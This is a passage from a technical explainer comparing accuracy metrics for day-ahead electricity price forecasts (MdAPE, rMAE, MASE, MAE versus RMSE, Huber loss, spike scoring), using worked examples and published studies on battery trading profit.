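The median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) is the median of the absolute percentage errors instead of their mean. It is 15% for A's six errors and 44% for B's. The size of the few largest errors doesn't affect it, so a price of exactly zero can be counted as an infinite error.

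In *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) compared error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series. Their criteria included reliability and protection against outliers, and they recommended MdAPE for choosing between methods when many series are available. Protection against outliers is an advantage for economic series, where an outlier may come from a strike or a change in definitions.

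For electricity prices, the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) removes too much of the effect of large errors. A's MdAPE could not have risen above 20%, however badly it had missed the €300 spike. A model can be arbitrarily wrong in just under half of all hours without affecting the median, and both spikes and negative prices are far rarer than that. A year's MdAPE also cannot be calculated from its monthly MdAPEs.

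The second-hand electronics study also reports the 90th percentile of the percentage errors, to show how large the worst errors are. In a power market, that percentile mostly measures how common low prices are. With 11% of French hours at or below zero in the first half of 2026, it would probably fall among the errors from hours when the price was near zero.

### Adding a constant to every price

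The last repair adds a fixed amount c to every actual value and every forecast, as the network charge did earlier, so the denominator becomes |y + c|. With c at €100, A scores 4.6% and B 9.8%.

The constant has to exceed the magnitude of the most negative price, or some shifted prices will again be near zero. The German auction's floor is −€500, so only a constant above €500 is always safe. At €500, A's score on the six prices falls to 1.7% and B's to 2.5%. A trader would not regard an average miss of €12.70 on prices that average €85 as a 1.7% error. As the constant grows, the score approaches MAE divided by the constant, and its ranking of forecasts approaches MAE's.

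### The repairs compared

All the repairs below rank A ahead of B, as MAE does. The zero-forecast column shows whether each repair stops a useless forecast from scoring best.

| Repair | A | B | Zero in every hour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MAPE) | 144% | 507% | 100% | Prices near zero decide the score |
| Drop prices within €1 of zero | 13% | 49% | 100% | Ignores some hours; depends on the cut-off |
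| Floor of €10 under the denominator | 18% | 64% | 84% | Depends on the floor |
| wMAPE over the whole period | 14.3% | 15.8% | 100% | Depends on the average price; unstable over short windows |
| Winsorised MAPE | 16% | 65% | 100% | Fails when low prices are common |
| Divide by the forecast | 29% | 87% | undefined | Favours high forecasts |
| sMAPE | 39% | 79% | 200% | 200% for any forecast with the wrong sign; several definitions |
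| MAAPE | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.79 | Hard to read; low prices still dominate |
| MdAPE | 15% | 44% | 100% | Ignores the size of the worst errors |
| Add €100 to every price | 4.6% | 9.8% | 34% | Percentages lose their meaning; depends on the constant |

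## Comparing accuracy across markets with a naive forecast

A mean absolute error (MAE) of €15 may be good in one market and poor in another, and percentage errors are unreliable where prices are often near zero. Averaging errors in euros over several markets lets the markets with the largest errors dominate. Armstrong and Collopy describe an extreme case from the M-competition, which covered 1,001 series. The statistician Chatfield re-examined its results in 1988 and found that just five series largely determined the ranking of methods by root mean squared error (RMSE).

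One solution is to divide a model's error by that of a naive forecast, which repeats an earlier price, such as the price at the same hour a week before. The units cancel, and a score below 1 means the model beat the naive forecast.

### Relative MAE on the six prices

Relative MAE (rMAE) compares the two errors over the same test period:

rMAE = MAE of the model / MAE of the naive forecast

Suppose last week's prices in the six hours of the worked example were €70, €100, €40, €30, €20 and €180. As forecasts of this week's prices, they are off by €10, €20, €20, €29.50, €30 and €120, so the naive forecast's MAE is €229.50 / 6 = €38.25. The last column gives relative RMSE, the model's RMSE divided by the naive forecast's RMSE.

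| Forecast | MAE | rMAE | RMSE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's prices | 38.25 | 1 | 53.3 | 1 |
| A | 12.7 | 0.33 | 24.7 | 0.46 |
| B | 14.0 | 0.37 | 14.0 | 0.26 |
| Zero in every hour | 88.4 | 2.31 | 136.2 | 2.55 |

Forecast A's errors are a third as large as those from repeating last week's prices, while the zero forecast's are more than twice as large. The price of €0.50 doesn't inflate rMAE, because rMAE never divides by a price. Adding a €20 network charge to every price and forecast, including last week's prices, would leave the errors and rMAE unchanged but would change weighted MAPE.

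A model can have a lower MAE in one market than in another but do worse relative to a naive forecast, as the Australian results of Gani and colleagues show. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, their model TimeMixer had an MAE of 89 Australian dollars in Queensland and 96 in South Australia. Its rMAE was 1.12 in Queensland and 0.78 in South Australia, so repeating last week's prices would have been more accurate than TimeMixer in Queensland. Of the 90 rMAEs they report, for nine models in five regions at two horizons, four are above 1, all in Queensland.

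The averaging has to come before the division. Averaging the hourly ratios of the model's error to the naive error brings back MAPE's problem, because a naive error can be zero. If last week's price in hour 3 had also been €20, that hour's ratio would be infinite for both A and B, while A's rMAE would rise only from 0.33 to 0.36. Two Sundays in a row with a midday price of exactly zero would have the same effect in a real market.

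Relative scores also make models look better in markets with isolated spikes. If the price jumps by €500 for one hour, a forecast that repeats last week's price is off by about €500 twice, during the spike and a week later, when it repeats the spike. A model that misses the spike is off by €500 only once. If such spikes caused nearly all the error in a market, a model that missed every one would still have an rMAE of about 0.5 and a relative RMSE of about 0.71, the square root of one half. A low score in a spiky market is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast spikes.

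### Squared-error versions

Relative RMSE gives the same ranking of models as RMSE on a single test period, so B beats A on both. Some forecasters instead report a skill score, usually 1 minus the ratio, so that higher is better. A's skill score is 0.54 if the ratio uses RMSE and 0.79 if it uses mean squared error (MSE), so readers need to know which metric was used. *Data-driven Day Ahead Market Prices Forecasting* (2025) reports an RMSE-based skill score alongside RMSE, MAE and MAPE, because those metrics may not be enough for comparing models across datasets or locations.

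"Relative RMSE" can mean the RMSE divided by the naive forecast's RMSE or the RMSE divided by the average price. Ben Amor and Ziel (2025) report both in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* and recommend the second for comparing accuracy when price levels shift. On the six prices, the second measure is 0.29 for A and 0.16 for B, but including the €20 network charge lowers A's score to 0.23, although the errors are the same. Dividing by the naive forecast's RMSE avoids this problem.

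Koechlin and colleagues apply the same idea to whole supply and demand curves. They average the absolute error in the forecast quantity over all possible prices, then divide this average by the error of a naive forecast of the curve so that scores can be compared across markets.

### MASE and the case for it

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) takes its divisor from the data used for fitting instead of the test period:

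MASE = MAE of the model on the test period / MAE of the naive forecast on the fitting data

Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* as the standard way to compare accuracy across series. They tested previously recommended metrics on three real series: one from the M3-competition, Disney's monthly stock returns and a company's monthly lubricant sales. The returns and the sales included zeros, and some of the returns were negative. MASE was the only metric tested that worked for all three, because the others gave infinite or undefined values. MASE is undefined only if the naive forecast was exactly right throughout the fitting data.

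Hyndman and Koehler also avoided the test period because a relative MAE requires several forecasts of the same series, so it can't measure accuracy at a single horizon when each series has only one forecast for that horizon. An average over years of fitting data is also rarely tiny, while a single naive error can be. These advantages matter in contests with thousands of short series, but much less for electricity, where two years of hourly prices give more than 17,000 naive errors.

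In the original version of MASE, the naive forecast repeats the previous value. For hourly prices, that is the price one hour earlier, which a day-ahead forecaster doesn't know. Prices usually change less in an hour than in a day, so the divisor is small, and a day-ahead model can beat every naive forecast available at the time and still have a MASE above 1. Forecasters can avoid this by using a seasonal naive forecast in the divisor, such as the price at the same hour a week before.

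*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) supports MASE because it works with the Diebold–Mariano test, a common test of whether two models differ by more than chance. The test needs errors with a finite variance. In 10,000 simulated comparisons of two equally accurate models, the test behaved as the theory predicted with squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, but its results were far from the theory with percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors divided hour by hour by a naive error.

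His result is no reason to prefer MASE to MAE or rMAE, because dividing all errors by the same number doesn't change the test's result. It is also weak evidence about the version of symmetric MAPE capped at 200%, because he tested a version with no upper limit.

### Objections to MASE for electricity prices

Lago and colleagues argue that MASE is unsuitable for electricity prices and that new methods should always report rMAE. Most of their objections concern MASE's dependence on the fitting data, which can differ between models. Their own linear models used between 8 weeks and 4 years of past prices, so each would have a different MASE divisor.

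Different divisors can reverse a ranking. Suppose the naive forecast had an MAE of €20 on the data used to fit A and €30 on the data used to fit B. A's MASE would be 0.63 and B's 0.47, although A has the lower MAE.

When forecasters refit a model every day on a moving window, its fitting data change daily. If MASE then uses a separate divisor for each day's errors, days that follow a calm window count more than days that follow a turbulent one, and the score can rank models differently from MAE even if they all use the same window. When forecasters average several models with different windows, as Lago and colleagues do, the combined forecast has no single set of fitting data, so its MASE is undefined.

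These problems come from tying the divisor to each model's own fitting data. An evaluator can avoid them by choosing one stretch of past prices, such as the year before the test period, and using it for every model and combination. MASE then ranks models exactly as MAE does. Lago and colleagues themselves write that the two metrics give the same ranking, which is true only with a shared divisor.

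Their remaining objection applies even with a shared divisor. Electricity prices can be calm for years and then turbulent, so the fitting data may be a poor guide to how hard the test period is to forecast. The table gives two invented cases in which the model's test-period errors are 60% of the naive forecast's.

| Fitting data | Test period | Naive MAE, fitting data | Naive MAE, test period | Model's MAE | MASE | rMAE |
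|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Calm | €60 | €20 | €12 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Calm | Spikes | €20 | €60 | €36 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

MASE differs by a factor of nine, and in the second case it is above 1, even though the model clearly beat the naive forecast. Real changes can be about as large. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested several models on German prices before, during and after the energy crisis. The MAE of the linear regression LEAR rose from €7.88 between January and August 2021 to €32.54 between September 2021 and mid-January 2023. With a divisor from before 2021, its MASE would have quadrupled, even if its advantage over the naive forecast had stayed the same.

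This is a strong argument against using MASE to compare markets or years, but it does not affect the ranking of models on one test period. rMAE still depends on market conditions, and Lago and colleagues say only that rMAE mitigates the problem. MASE is more convenient for scoring each day's forecasts as prices come in, because its divisor is known in advance, while the divisor of rMAE changes until the test period ends.

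### Choosing the naive forecast

Lago and colleagues list three naive forecasts for day-ahead prices. Each uses the price at the same hour on an earlier day, and they differ only in which day.

The table applies them to an invented market where prices are €40 lower on weekends and the general level rises by €2 a day. The last column is the rMAE of a model with an MAE of €4.

| Naive forecast | Tuesday to Friday | Saturday, Sunday and Monday | Naive MAE | rMAE of the model |
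|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | Day before | Day before | €12.86 | 0.31 |
| Last week | Week before | Week before | €14.00 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | Day before | Week before | €7.14 | 0.56 |

Repeating yesterday's price gives large errors on Saturdays and Mondays, when the price moves between weekday and weekend levels. Repeating last week's price avoids those errors but lags the trend by a week. The mixed forecast avoids most of both problems and is the hardest to beat, so the same model looks only about half as good against it.

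The choice of naive forecast can't change the ranking of models on one test period, because it only changes the number that every MAE is divided by. If yesterday's prices in the six hours were €90, €105, €30, €10, €5 and €220, using them as the forecast would give an MAE of €23.25. A's rMAE would rise from 0.33 to 0.54 and B's from 0.37 to 0.60, but A's would still be 10% lower than B's. Lago and colleagues prefer last week's price partly because the choice doesn't affect the ranking. Last week's price is easier to compute than the mixed forecast and, unlike yesterday's price, it captures the weekly pattern.

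The choice of naive forecast matters when comparing numbers from different papers. Grivas and colleagues, Ben Amor and Ziel, and Gani and colleagues all divide by the error of last week's price, while El Mahtout and Ziel use the mixed forecast. *Data-driven Day Ahead Market Prices Forecasting* uses a naive forecast that repeats the most recently observed prices, and stresses that the choice of reference model is crucial.

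For Germany, Grivas and colleagues reported a lowest rMAE of 0.43, and El Mahtout and Ziel reported 0.32. These two numbers alone don't show that the second model was a quarter more accurate, because the naive forecasts and the test periods both differ. The mixed forecast is probably harder to beat, which would make the real gap larger. One test period covers 2022 to 2025, including the energy crisis, and the other covers January 2023 to January 2025.

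When a paper reports both MAE and rMAE, readers can divide the first by the second to get the naive forecast's MAE. One of El Mahtout and Ziel's best forecasts, a weighted average of models that each combine a linear regression with a small neural network, had an MAE of €11.66 and an rMAE of 0.32 in Germany, and an MAE of €10.79 and an rMAE of 0.35 in Spain. The naive MAE was therefore about €36.5 in Germany and €31.0 in Spain. Their forecast had a lower MAE in Spain because prices there were easier to forecast, but it improved on the naive forecast by more in Germany.

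The comparison also depends on the model. All 18 models in that study had a lower MAE in Spain than in Germany, but 17 had a higher rMAE in Spain. The exception was LEAR, with an rMAE of 0.43 in Spain and 0.44 in Germany. An rMAE measures how much a particular model improves on a particular naive forecast, so it isn't enough by itself to determine which market is easier to forecast.

The naive forecast should also cover the same hours as the model. The formula in Gani and colleagues scores the naive forecast only from the second week of the test period, because it uses earlier prices only from within that period. This leaves out about 4% of the half-hours in their half-year of data. The effect is probably small, but a spike in the first week would raise the model's error and not the naive forecast's. Using prices from the week before the test period for the first week's naive forecasts avoids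 this.

### Averaging relative scores over markets

Researchers who test a model in several markets often average its rMAEs, which keeps a market from counting more merely because its errors are larger in euros. Grivas and colleagues weight their six price areas equally and report an average rMAE of 0.501 for both Boosting with Multiple Testing and Elastic Net, and 0.514 for the lasso.

The ordinary average of error ratios can make either forecast seem better, depending on which one's error is the denominator. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) illustrate this in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* with two series. If a model halves the naive error in one series and doubles it in the other, the ratios are 0.5 and 2 and their average is 1.25, so the naive forecast seems better. But the naive forecast's errors relative to the model's are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so the model seems better.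 They recommend the geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root. Here it is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 whichever error is the denominator, so the forecasts tie.

MASE pooled over many series is a weighted arithmetic mean of each series' ratio of forecast error to naive error. It is therefore also biased towards the naive forecast, and a few series with very small naive errors can dominate it.

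Taking the arithmetic mean of relative MAEs (the model's MAE divided by the naive forecast's) across markets can make the winning model depend on the choice of naive forecast. For example, model X has an MAE of €10 in one market and €20 in another, and model Y has €12 and €16. A naive forecast that repeats last week's prices has MAEs of €20 and €50 in the two markets, and one that repeats yesterday's prices has €25 and €40. The mean relative MAE is 0.45 for X and 0.46 for Y with last week's prices, but 0.45 for X and 0.44 for Y with yesterday's.

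| Naive forecast | Model | rMAE, market 1 | rMAE, market 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | X | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.447 |
| Last week | Y | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.438 |
| Yesterday | X | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.447 |
| Yesterday | Y | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.438 |

X has the lower ordinary average with last week's prices, and Y has it with yesterday's. The geometric mean favours Y both times. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the geometric mean of the model's MAEs divided by the geometric mean of the naive MAEs, and all models share that divisor. So the choice of naive forecast can never change the ranking. (The geometric means in the table are also the same numbers for both naive forecasts, but only because 20 × 50 equals 25 × 40.)

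Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, give a procedure for the calculation:

1. In each series, divide the model's MAE by the naive MAE on the same test period.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio and multiply it by the number of forecasts in that series.
3. Add up the results, divide by the total number of forecasts and apply the exponential function.

The method was tested on monthly demand forecasts for 412 household and personal care products, which experts at the manufacturer had often adjusted by hand. The benchmark was the original statistical forecast rather than a naive one. The adjustments lowered MAE by 10% on average, based on the geometric mean, but raised MAPE from 48% to 57%. For upward adjustments, MASE stayed at 0.97, while the geometric mean showed a 4% improvement.

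The choice of average has mattered much less in electricity studies, which cover a few markets with long test periods. The six rMAEs in Boosting with Multiple Testing have a geometric mean of 0.500 and an arithmetic mean of 0.501. For the nine Australian models, the two means give the same ranking at both horizons. They differ most for TimeMixer, which has an arithmetic mean of 0.879 and a geometric mean of 0.869. The gap is larger when a model does very well in some markets and worse than the naive forecast in others.

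The geometric mean is zero if the model is perfect in any one market, and one very low ratio pulls it down sharply. For example, ratios of 0.1 and 1 have a geometric mean of 0.32 and an ordinary average of 0.55. The geometric mean is also somewhat biased when a series has fewer than about five forecasts, which is not a concern with a year of hourly prices. Davydenko and Fildes suggest dropping the most extreme 5% of results at each end, but with five or six markets that removes nothing.

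Neither average measures the financial cost of forecast errors. A company that trades the same volume in every market, all priced in euros, can average its MAEs, because an error of €10 costs it about the same everywhere. Averages of rMAE are better suited to comparing forecasting methods, but the separate scores for each market are still worth reporting. TimeMixer's average rMAE was 0.88 for forecasts 24 hours ahead, but in Queensland it was less accurate than using last week's prices as the forecast.

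## MAE or RMSE for spiky electricity prices

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) can rank forecasts differently, as they did in the five-market benchmark by Lago and colleagues. The table compares the average forecast of their four neural networks with the average forecast of their four versions of LEAR. Scores are in €/MWh, or $/MWh for PJM.

| Market | MAE, networks | MAE, LEAR | RMSE, networks | RMSE, LEAR |
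|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 1.67 | 1.74 | 3.33 | 3.36 |
| PJM (United States) | 2.78 | 3.01 | 4.64 | 5.13 |
| Belgium | 5.82 | 6.14 | 16.13 | 15.97 |
| France | 3.91 | 3.98 | 11.74 | 10.68 |
| Germany | 3.44 | 3.61 | 6.00 | 6.51 |

The networks have the lower MAE in all five markets, but LEAR has the lower RMSE in Belgium and France. The networks' RMSE is at most twice their MAE in the other three markets but about three times their MAE in these two, so a few very large errors determine the RMSE ranking there. The MAE and RMSE rankings differ more for single models. In France, the version of LEAR fitted to the last 84 days ranked seventh of eight by MAE and first by RMSE.

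Training probably explains part of this. The networks minimised absolute errors in training and LEAR minimised squared errors, so each did better on the metric closer to its training loss.

### The case for MAE

Lago and colleagues prefer metrics based on absolute errors because, they argue, risks, profits and costs in most electricity trading depend linearly on the price and on the forecast error. A company that buys 100 megawatt-hours pays €100 more when the price rises by €1, whether from €50 to €51 or from €500 to €501. On this view, a €60 error is 30 times as bad as a €2 error, but squaring the errors makes it count 900 times as much.

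They concede that LEAR is fitted to predict the mean, which is an argument for scoring it with squared errors, but they reply that LEAR uses squared errors partly because fast algorithms exist for them. They also write that their RMSE results were qualitatively the same as their MAE results, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for Belgium and France. They do not reject RMSE, but they advise against using it alone.

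### The case for RMSE

Uniejewski and Ziel (2025), in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*, used RMSE as their main metric and MAE as a secondary metric. They note that MAE rewards forecasts of the median, while people in most markets, including electricity, usually care about the mean.

The mean and median price can be far apart because of the shape of the supply curve. Uniejewski and Ziel illustrate this with a curve on which the price is €92 if demand left over after wind and solar is exactly 30 gigawatts. If that demand is uncertain but centred on 30 gigawatts, the expected price is about €122, because demand above 30 gigawatts raises the price by more than demand below it lowers the price.

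The same happens in the earlier invented market, where coal plants offer power at €90, gas plants at €120 and reserve plants at €600. Suppose demand will be 50 gigawatts with probability 0.8, and 44 or 56 with probability 0.1 each. Expected demand is 50 gigawatts, which gives a price of €120. That is also the median price, but the mean price is 0.1 × 90 + 0.8 × 120 + 0.1 × 600 = €165.

Uniejewski and Ziel applied this idea by adding forecasts of the whole range of possible demand and renewable output to their models. On German prices from 2018 to 2023, the best version cut the RMSE of a small regression from €26.86 to €23.92 and its MAE from €14.63 to €13.05, both by about 11%. The ten models in their summary table rank in almost the same order under both metrics. All ten aim to predict the mean, so this is some evidence that the choice of metric matters less when models have the same target.

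### What linear costs imply

Suppose a factory needs power for one hour tomorrow. It can accept a fixed offer of €90 per megawatt-hour today or wait for the auction. As in the earlier three-price example, the auction price will be €10 with probability 0.3, €60 with probability 0.5 and €400 with probability 0.2.

The median is €60, so a factory that trusts a median forecast waits for the auction and pays €113 on average, €23 more than the fixed offer. A forecast of the mean, €113, would have led it to accept the offer. The factory's bill is linear in the price, so the average bill depends only on the average price. Linear costs are therefore a reason to want a forecast of the mean, which RMSE rewards and MAE does not.

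A similar argument shows how the cost of a forecast error grows with its size. Imagine many companies in the factory's position, one with a fixed offer at each whole euro. The forecast is €60 and the price turns out to be €100. Companies with offers below €60 rightly accept them, and those with offers above €100 rightly wait. The 40 or so companies with offers in between wrongly wait and pay €100, so a company with an offer of €70 loses €30 and one with an offer of €90 loses €10. Their average loss is €20, and their total loss is about 40 × 20 = €800.

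If the forecast had been €20, about 80 companies would have gone wrong and lost €40 each on average, or €3,200 in total. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, because more companies make the wrong choice and each loses more by it. For an error e, the total is

|e| × |e|/2 = e²/2

which is half the squared error. Although every company's bill is linear in the price, their combined loss follows RMSE's rule.

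MAE instead matches a situation where every wrong decision costs the same amount, however far off the price was. If each wrong decision by the companies above cost a flat €20, the total loss would be €800 for an error of €40 and €1,600 for an error of €80.

The argument for squared error is weaker at very high prices because it assumes that companies' decisions depend on every possible price equally often. Few decisions depend on whether the price will be €700 or €900. Suppose the fixed offers run only up to €300, and the forecast is €120. Once the price is above €300, about 180 companies have made the wrong choice, and each further euro costs them €180 in total. The loss then grows linearly, so squared error exaggerates it.

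Single hours also affect MAE less than RMSE, which is a practical advantage that does not depend on costs. If a model has an RMSE of €20 over a year of hourly prices, missing one spike by €700 instead of €500 raises its RMSE by about 3% and its MAE by only 2 cents. Published differences between leading models are often no larger than 3%, so one hour could decide which model has the lower RMSE.

### When a missed spike costs more than in proportion

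For a single user, the cost of a missed spike depends on what the user would have done with a better forecast. A gas plant with costs of €100 will run whether the forecast is €250 or €900, so it loses nothing if the forecast is €250 and the price reaches €900. It loses a lot if the forecast was €95 and the operator left the plant off.

The cost of a price forecast error rises faster than the error when volumes rise along with prices. For example, a retailer that sells to households at a fixed tariff buys power in advance for a normal winter evening, and a cold spell then raises both demand and the price. If demand is 10 megawatt-hours above plan and the price is €100 above forecast, the unforeseen price rise adds €1,000 to the cost of the extra power. If demand is 40 megawatt-hours above plan and the price is €400 above forecast, it adds €16,000, which is 16 times as much for a price error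 four times as large.

Cash flow is another reason to prefer RMSE. A small retailer has to pay the exchange long before its customers pay their bills, so it may be able to absorb ten misses of €100 spread over a year but not one miss of €1,000. For such a company, RMSE reflects the real cost of errors better than MAE, though even RMSE may understate it.

### Huber loss

Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. The evaluator chooses a cut-off δ, and the loss for an error e is

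e²/2 if |e| is at most δ

δ × (|e| − δ/2) if |e| is larger

The two formulas give the same value at the cut-off. Beyond it, each extra euro of error adds δ to the loss.

The combined loss of the companies with fixed offers is exactly the Huber loss if no company can lose more than δ from a wrong choice, perhaps because it can switch to its own generator.

The table gives the average Huber loss of forecasts A and B on the six prices of the worked example. A is close except for a €60 miss on the spike, and B is €14 off every time. The last column gives the best forecast in the three-price example, where the median price is €60 and the mean is €113.

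| Cut-off δ | A | B | Best forecast, three-price example |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 52.8 | 57.5 | €59 |
| €10 | 96.5 | 90.0 | €58 |
| €50 | 296.5 | 98.0 | €54 |
| €100 | 304.8 | 98.0 | €66 |
| €300 | 304.8 | 98.0 | €113 |

Under Huber loss, A scores better if the cut-off δ is below about €8, and B scores better if it is above. Using Huber loss therefore replaces the choice between MAE and RMSE with the choice of δ. The forecast that minimises Huber loss is also harder to describe than a mean or a median. With a cut-off of €50, it is €54, which is below both the mean and the median.

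Huber loss is more useful for fitting models than for reporting results. During fitting, it stops a few spikes from dominating the model's coefficients, and the modeller can choose the cut-off δ by testing several values on past data. As a reported score, it has no natural unit, and readers cannot compare Huber losses that use different values of δ. An evaluator who reports it should fix δ before seeing the results, for instance at the typical error of a naive forecast in the year before the test period.

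### Scoring spikes separately

Many studies score spikes separately because they matter so much to some users. Gani and colleagues pooled the highest and lowest 5% of Australian prices for the scores mentioned earlier, and also scored their nine models on half-hours with negative prices. The table gives the MAEs of four of the models, in Australian dollars, for forecasts 24 hours ahead.

| Model | All prices | Highest and lowest 5% | Negative prices |
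|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 69.9 | 342.2 | 71.6 |
| LSTM | 70.9 | 337.2 | 69.8 |
| TimeXer | 72.9 | 330.2 | 69.0 |
| DLinear | 82.1 | 371.2 | 89.2 |

Mamba had the lowest overall MAE of the nine models. TimeXer ranked fifth by that measure but was best on both extreme and negative prices. If the extremes make up exactly a tenth of the data, Mamba's MAE on the remaining prices was about 40 dollars and TimeXer's about 44.

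The scores do not establish that TimeXer is better at forecasting extremes, because Gani and colleagues selected the half-hours by their actual prices. A model can do well on such a selection simply by forecasting extreme prices too often.

In the six-price example, suppose an evaluator scores only prices above €200, which leaves hour 6, at €300. A misses it by €60 and B by €14, while a forecast of €300 in every hour is exactly right. Over all six hours, that constant forecast has an MAE of €215, against €12.7 for A. The evaluator never sees the constant forecast's false alarms because they fall in the excluded hours.

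Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. A forecaster who knows that only spikes will be scored does best by forecasting a spike whenever one is possible. In the three-price example, €400 is the best forecast if the evaluator scores only prices above €300, although the price reaches €400 only one time in five.

Pooling high and low extremes, as Gani and colleagues did, makes this harder to exploit but not impossible. A model can still gain by forecasting too high in the evening and too low at midday. A model can also improve its score on negative prices by forecasting low prices too often. None of the nine models seems to have done this. Their symmetric percentage errors on negative prices were between 171% and 192%, close to the 200% that a forecast with the wrong sign receives, so they probably forecast positive prices most of the time.

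### Scores for spikes that cannot be gamed

An evaluator can avoid the dilemma by using only information available before the auction to choose which hours to score. Gani and colleagues do this when they score each half-hour of the day separately. A model cannot improve its evening score by raising every evening forecast, because evenings without price spikes count too. In Queensland, MAE and RMSE were highest between about 16:00 and 20:30, as solar output fades. Models such as LSTM and Mamba lost less accuracy in those hours than TimeMixer and TimesNet.

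Other selections work in the same way, such as days when grid operators forecast high demand and little wind, or hours in which at least one competing model forecast a price above €200. Every model is then scored on the same hours, including those without a spike.

A second approach keeps all hours but counts only the part of each error that lies above a threshold t:

|max(y, t) − max(f, t)|

Here y is the actual price and f the forecast. With t at €200, every price and forecast below €200 counts as €200. On the six prices, A's errors add up to €60 and B's to €14, all from the spike hour. The forecast of €300 in every hour has no error in the spike hour but is €100 off in each of the other five, so its errors add up to €500.

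This score remains fair to a forecaster who gives the median, because raising all low prices to €200 does not change the order of the prices. The same adjustment does not work with squared errors. In the three-price example, it would turn the prices into €200, €200 and €400, whose mean is €240, so a forecaster who gave the true mean of €113 would score worse than one who gave €240.

For forecasts of the mean, the evaluator can instead add up only the losses of companies whose fixed offers are above €200. On the six prices, A then scores 1,800, B scores 98, and the forecast of €300 in every hour scores about 104,000.

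### Does lower error earn more?

A battery is the usual test case for the value of a price forecast, because its profit is easy to simulate. Its owner has to choose when to charge and sell before the auction sets the prices.

Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, compared 192 forecasts of German day-ahead prices for 2020 to 2024. They combined three types of model with eight specifications, fitted each combination to seven lengths of past data, and averaged the seven resulting forecasts to get an eighth. They then simulated two 3-megawatt-hour batteries that each run one full cycle a day, one charging in an hour and the other in three.

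In 2024 the one-hour battery earned between €83 and €103 per megawatt-hour a day, depending on the forecast. With perfect knowledge of prices, it would have earned €109.

The table shows the rank correlation between each accuracy measure and profit across the 192 forecasts, averaged over 365-day windows. Rank correlation compares the order of the forecasts on the measure with their order by profit. For every measure, more accurate forecasts tended to earn more, and a value of 1 would mean that they always did. The abstract of the 2025 version mentions seven measures, but the results cover these six.

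| Measure | What it compares | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Size of errors | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| MAE | Size of errors | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Error dispersion | Size of errors and whether they move together within a day | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Daily correlation | Order of the 24 forecasts and order of the 24 prices | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Hour deviation | Forecast and actual hours of the day's lowest and highest price | 0.76 | 0.84 |
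| Price deviation | Prices in those forecast hours and the day's true extremes | 0.96 | 0.90 |

MAE and RMSE were only weakly related to profit. Among the LEAR models, the correlation with profit for the one-hour battery was 0.002 for MAE and 0.06 for RMSE. These correlations are too similar to help choose between the two metrics.

This is probably because a battery's owner needs to know when prices will be highest and lowest, not the price level. On the six prices, forecasts A and B both identify hour 5 as the cheapest and hour 6 as the most expensive, so an owner using either would earn the full difference of €310, before losses and costs. A forecast that was €100 too high in every hour would earn the owner the same amount, even though its MAE would be €100.

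The strongest correlation in the table partly follows from how price deviation is defined. Price deviation adds up what the owner loses by buying and selling in the wrong hours, which for the one-hour battery is nearly the same as lost profit. Maciejowska and colleagues describe the two as closely related but not identical. The result for daily correlation is more informative because that measure does not use the prices at which the battery trades.

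Even daily correlation was not always reliable. For the one-hour battery, its link with profit fell to 0.26 by the end of 2024. The link between hour deviation and profit also weakened, from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year. More solar power has given many days two cheap periods, one at night and one at midday. A forecast that confuses the two is many hours off but may cost the battery's owner very little.

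MAE and RMSE were also poor guides to profit partly because all 192 forecasts came from sensible models. In 2022, trading on even the worst of them earned 81% of the profit possible with perfect knowledge. Error metrics are likely to predict profit better when some of the forecasts are bad. Maciejowska and colleagues revised the paper in March 2026, and the new abstract still reports only a weak link between the two metrics and battery income.

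### The lowest error was not the highest profit

Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, found much the same with a different battery strategy. They compared seven ways of choosing past data for the same linear regression. Their simulated battery loses 10% of the power when charging and another 10% when discharging, and trades only on days when the forecast price difference, after those losses, is at least €50.

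The table shows their results for Germany. It compares the method that had the lowest RMSE in each year with the one that earned the most.

| Year | Lowest RMSE | Its profit | Highest profit | RMSE of that method | Profit with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23.27 | €5,125 | €5,534 | 23.79 | €7,756 |
| 2022 | 41.88 | €24,439 | €24,896 | 43.03 | €29,759 |
| 2023 | 22.64 | €7,801 | €8,084 | 24.37 | €10,932 |
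| 2024 | 34.00 | €20,553 | €20,624 | 34.94 | €25,659 |

The most accurate method did not earn the most in any of the four years, in either Germany or Spain. In 2021, five of the other six methods earned more. In Spain in 2023, one method had a 4% lower RMSE than the simplest method but earned 24% less.

RMSE was still somewhat useful. The method with the highest RMSE earned the least in all four German years. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between low RMSE and high profit was about 0.4 in three of the years and 0.8 in 2022. With only seven methods these numbers are rough, but they suggest that RMSE is more useful for identifying the worst method than for choosing among the good ones.

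Some of the differences in profit may be due to luck. In 2021 the methods traded on roughly 120 days, and the profit from one trade typically varied by about €50. A few days could account for the whole €409 gap in profit between the most accurate method and the most profitable one.

### Day by day instead of model by model

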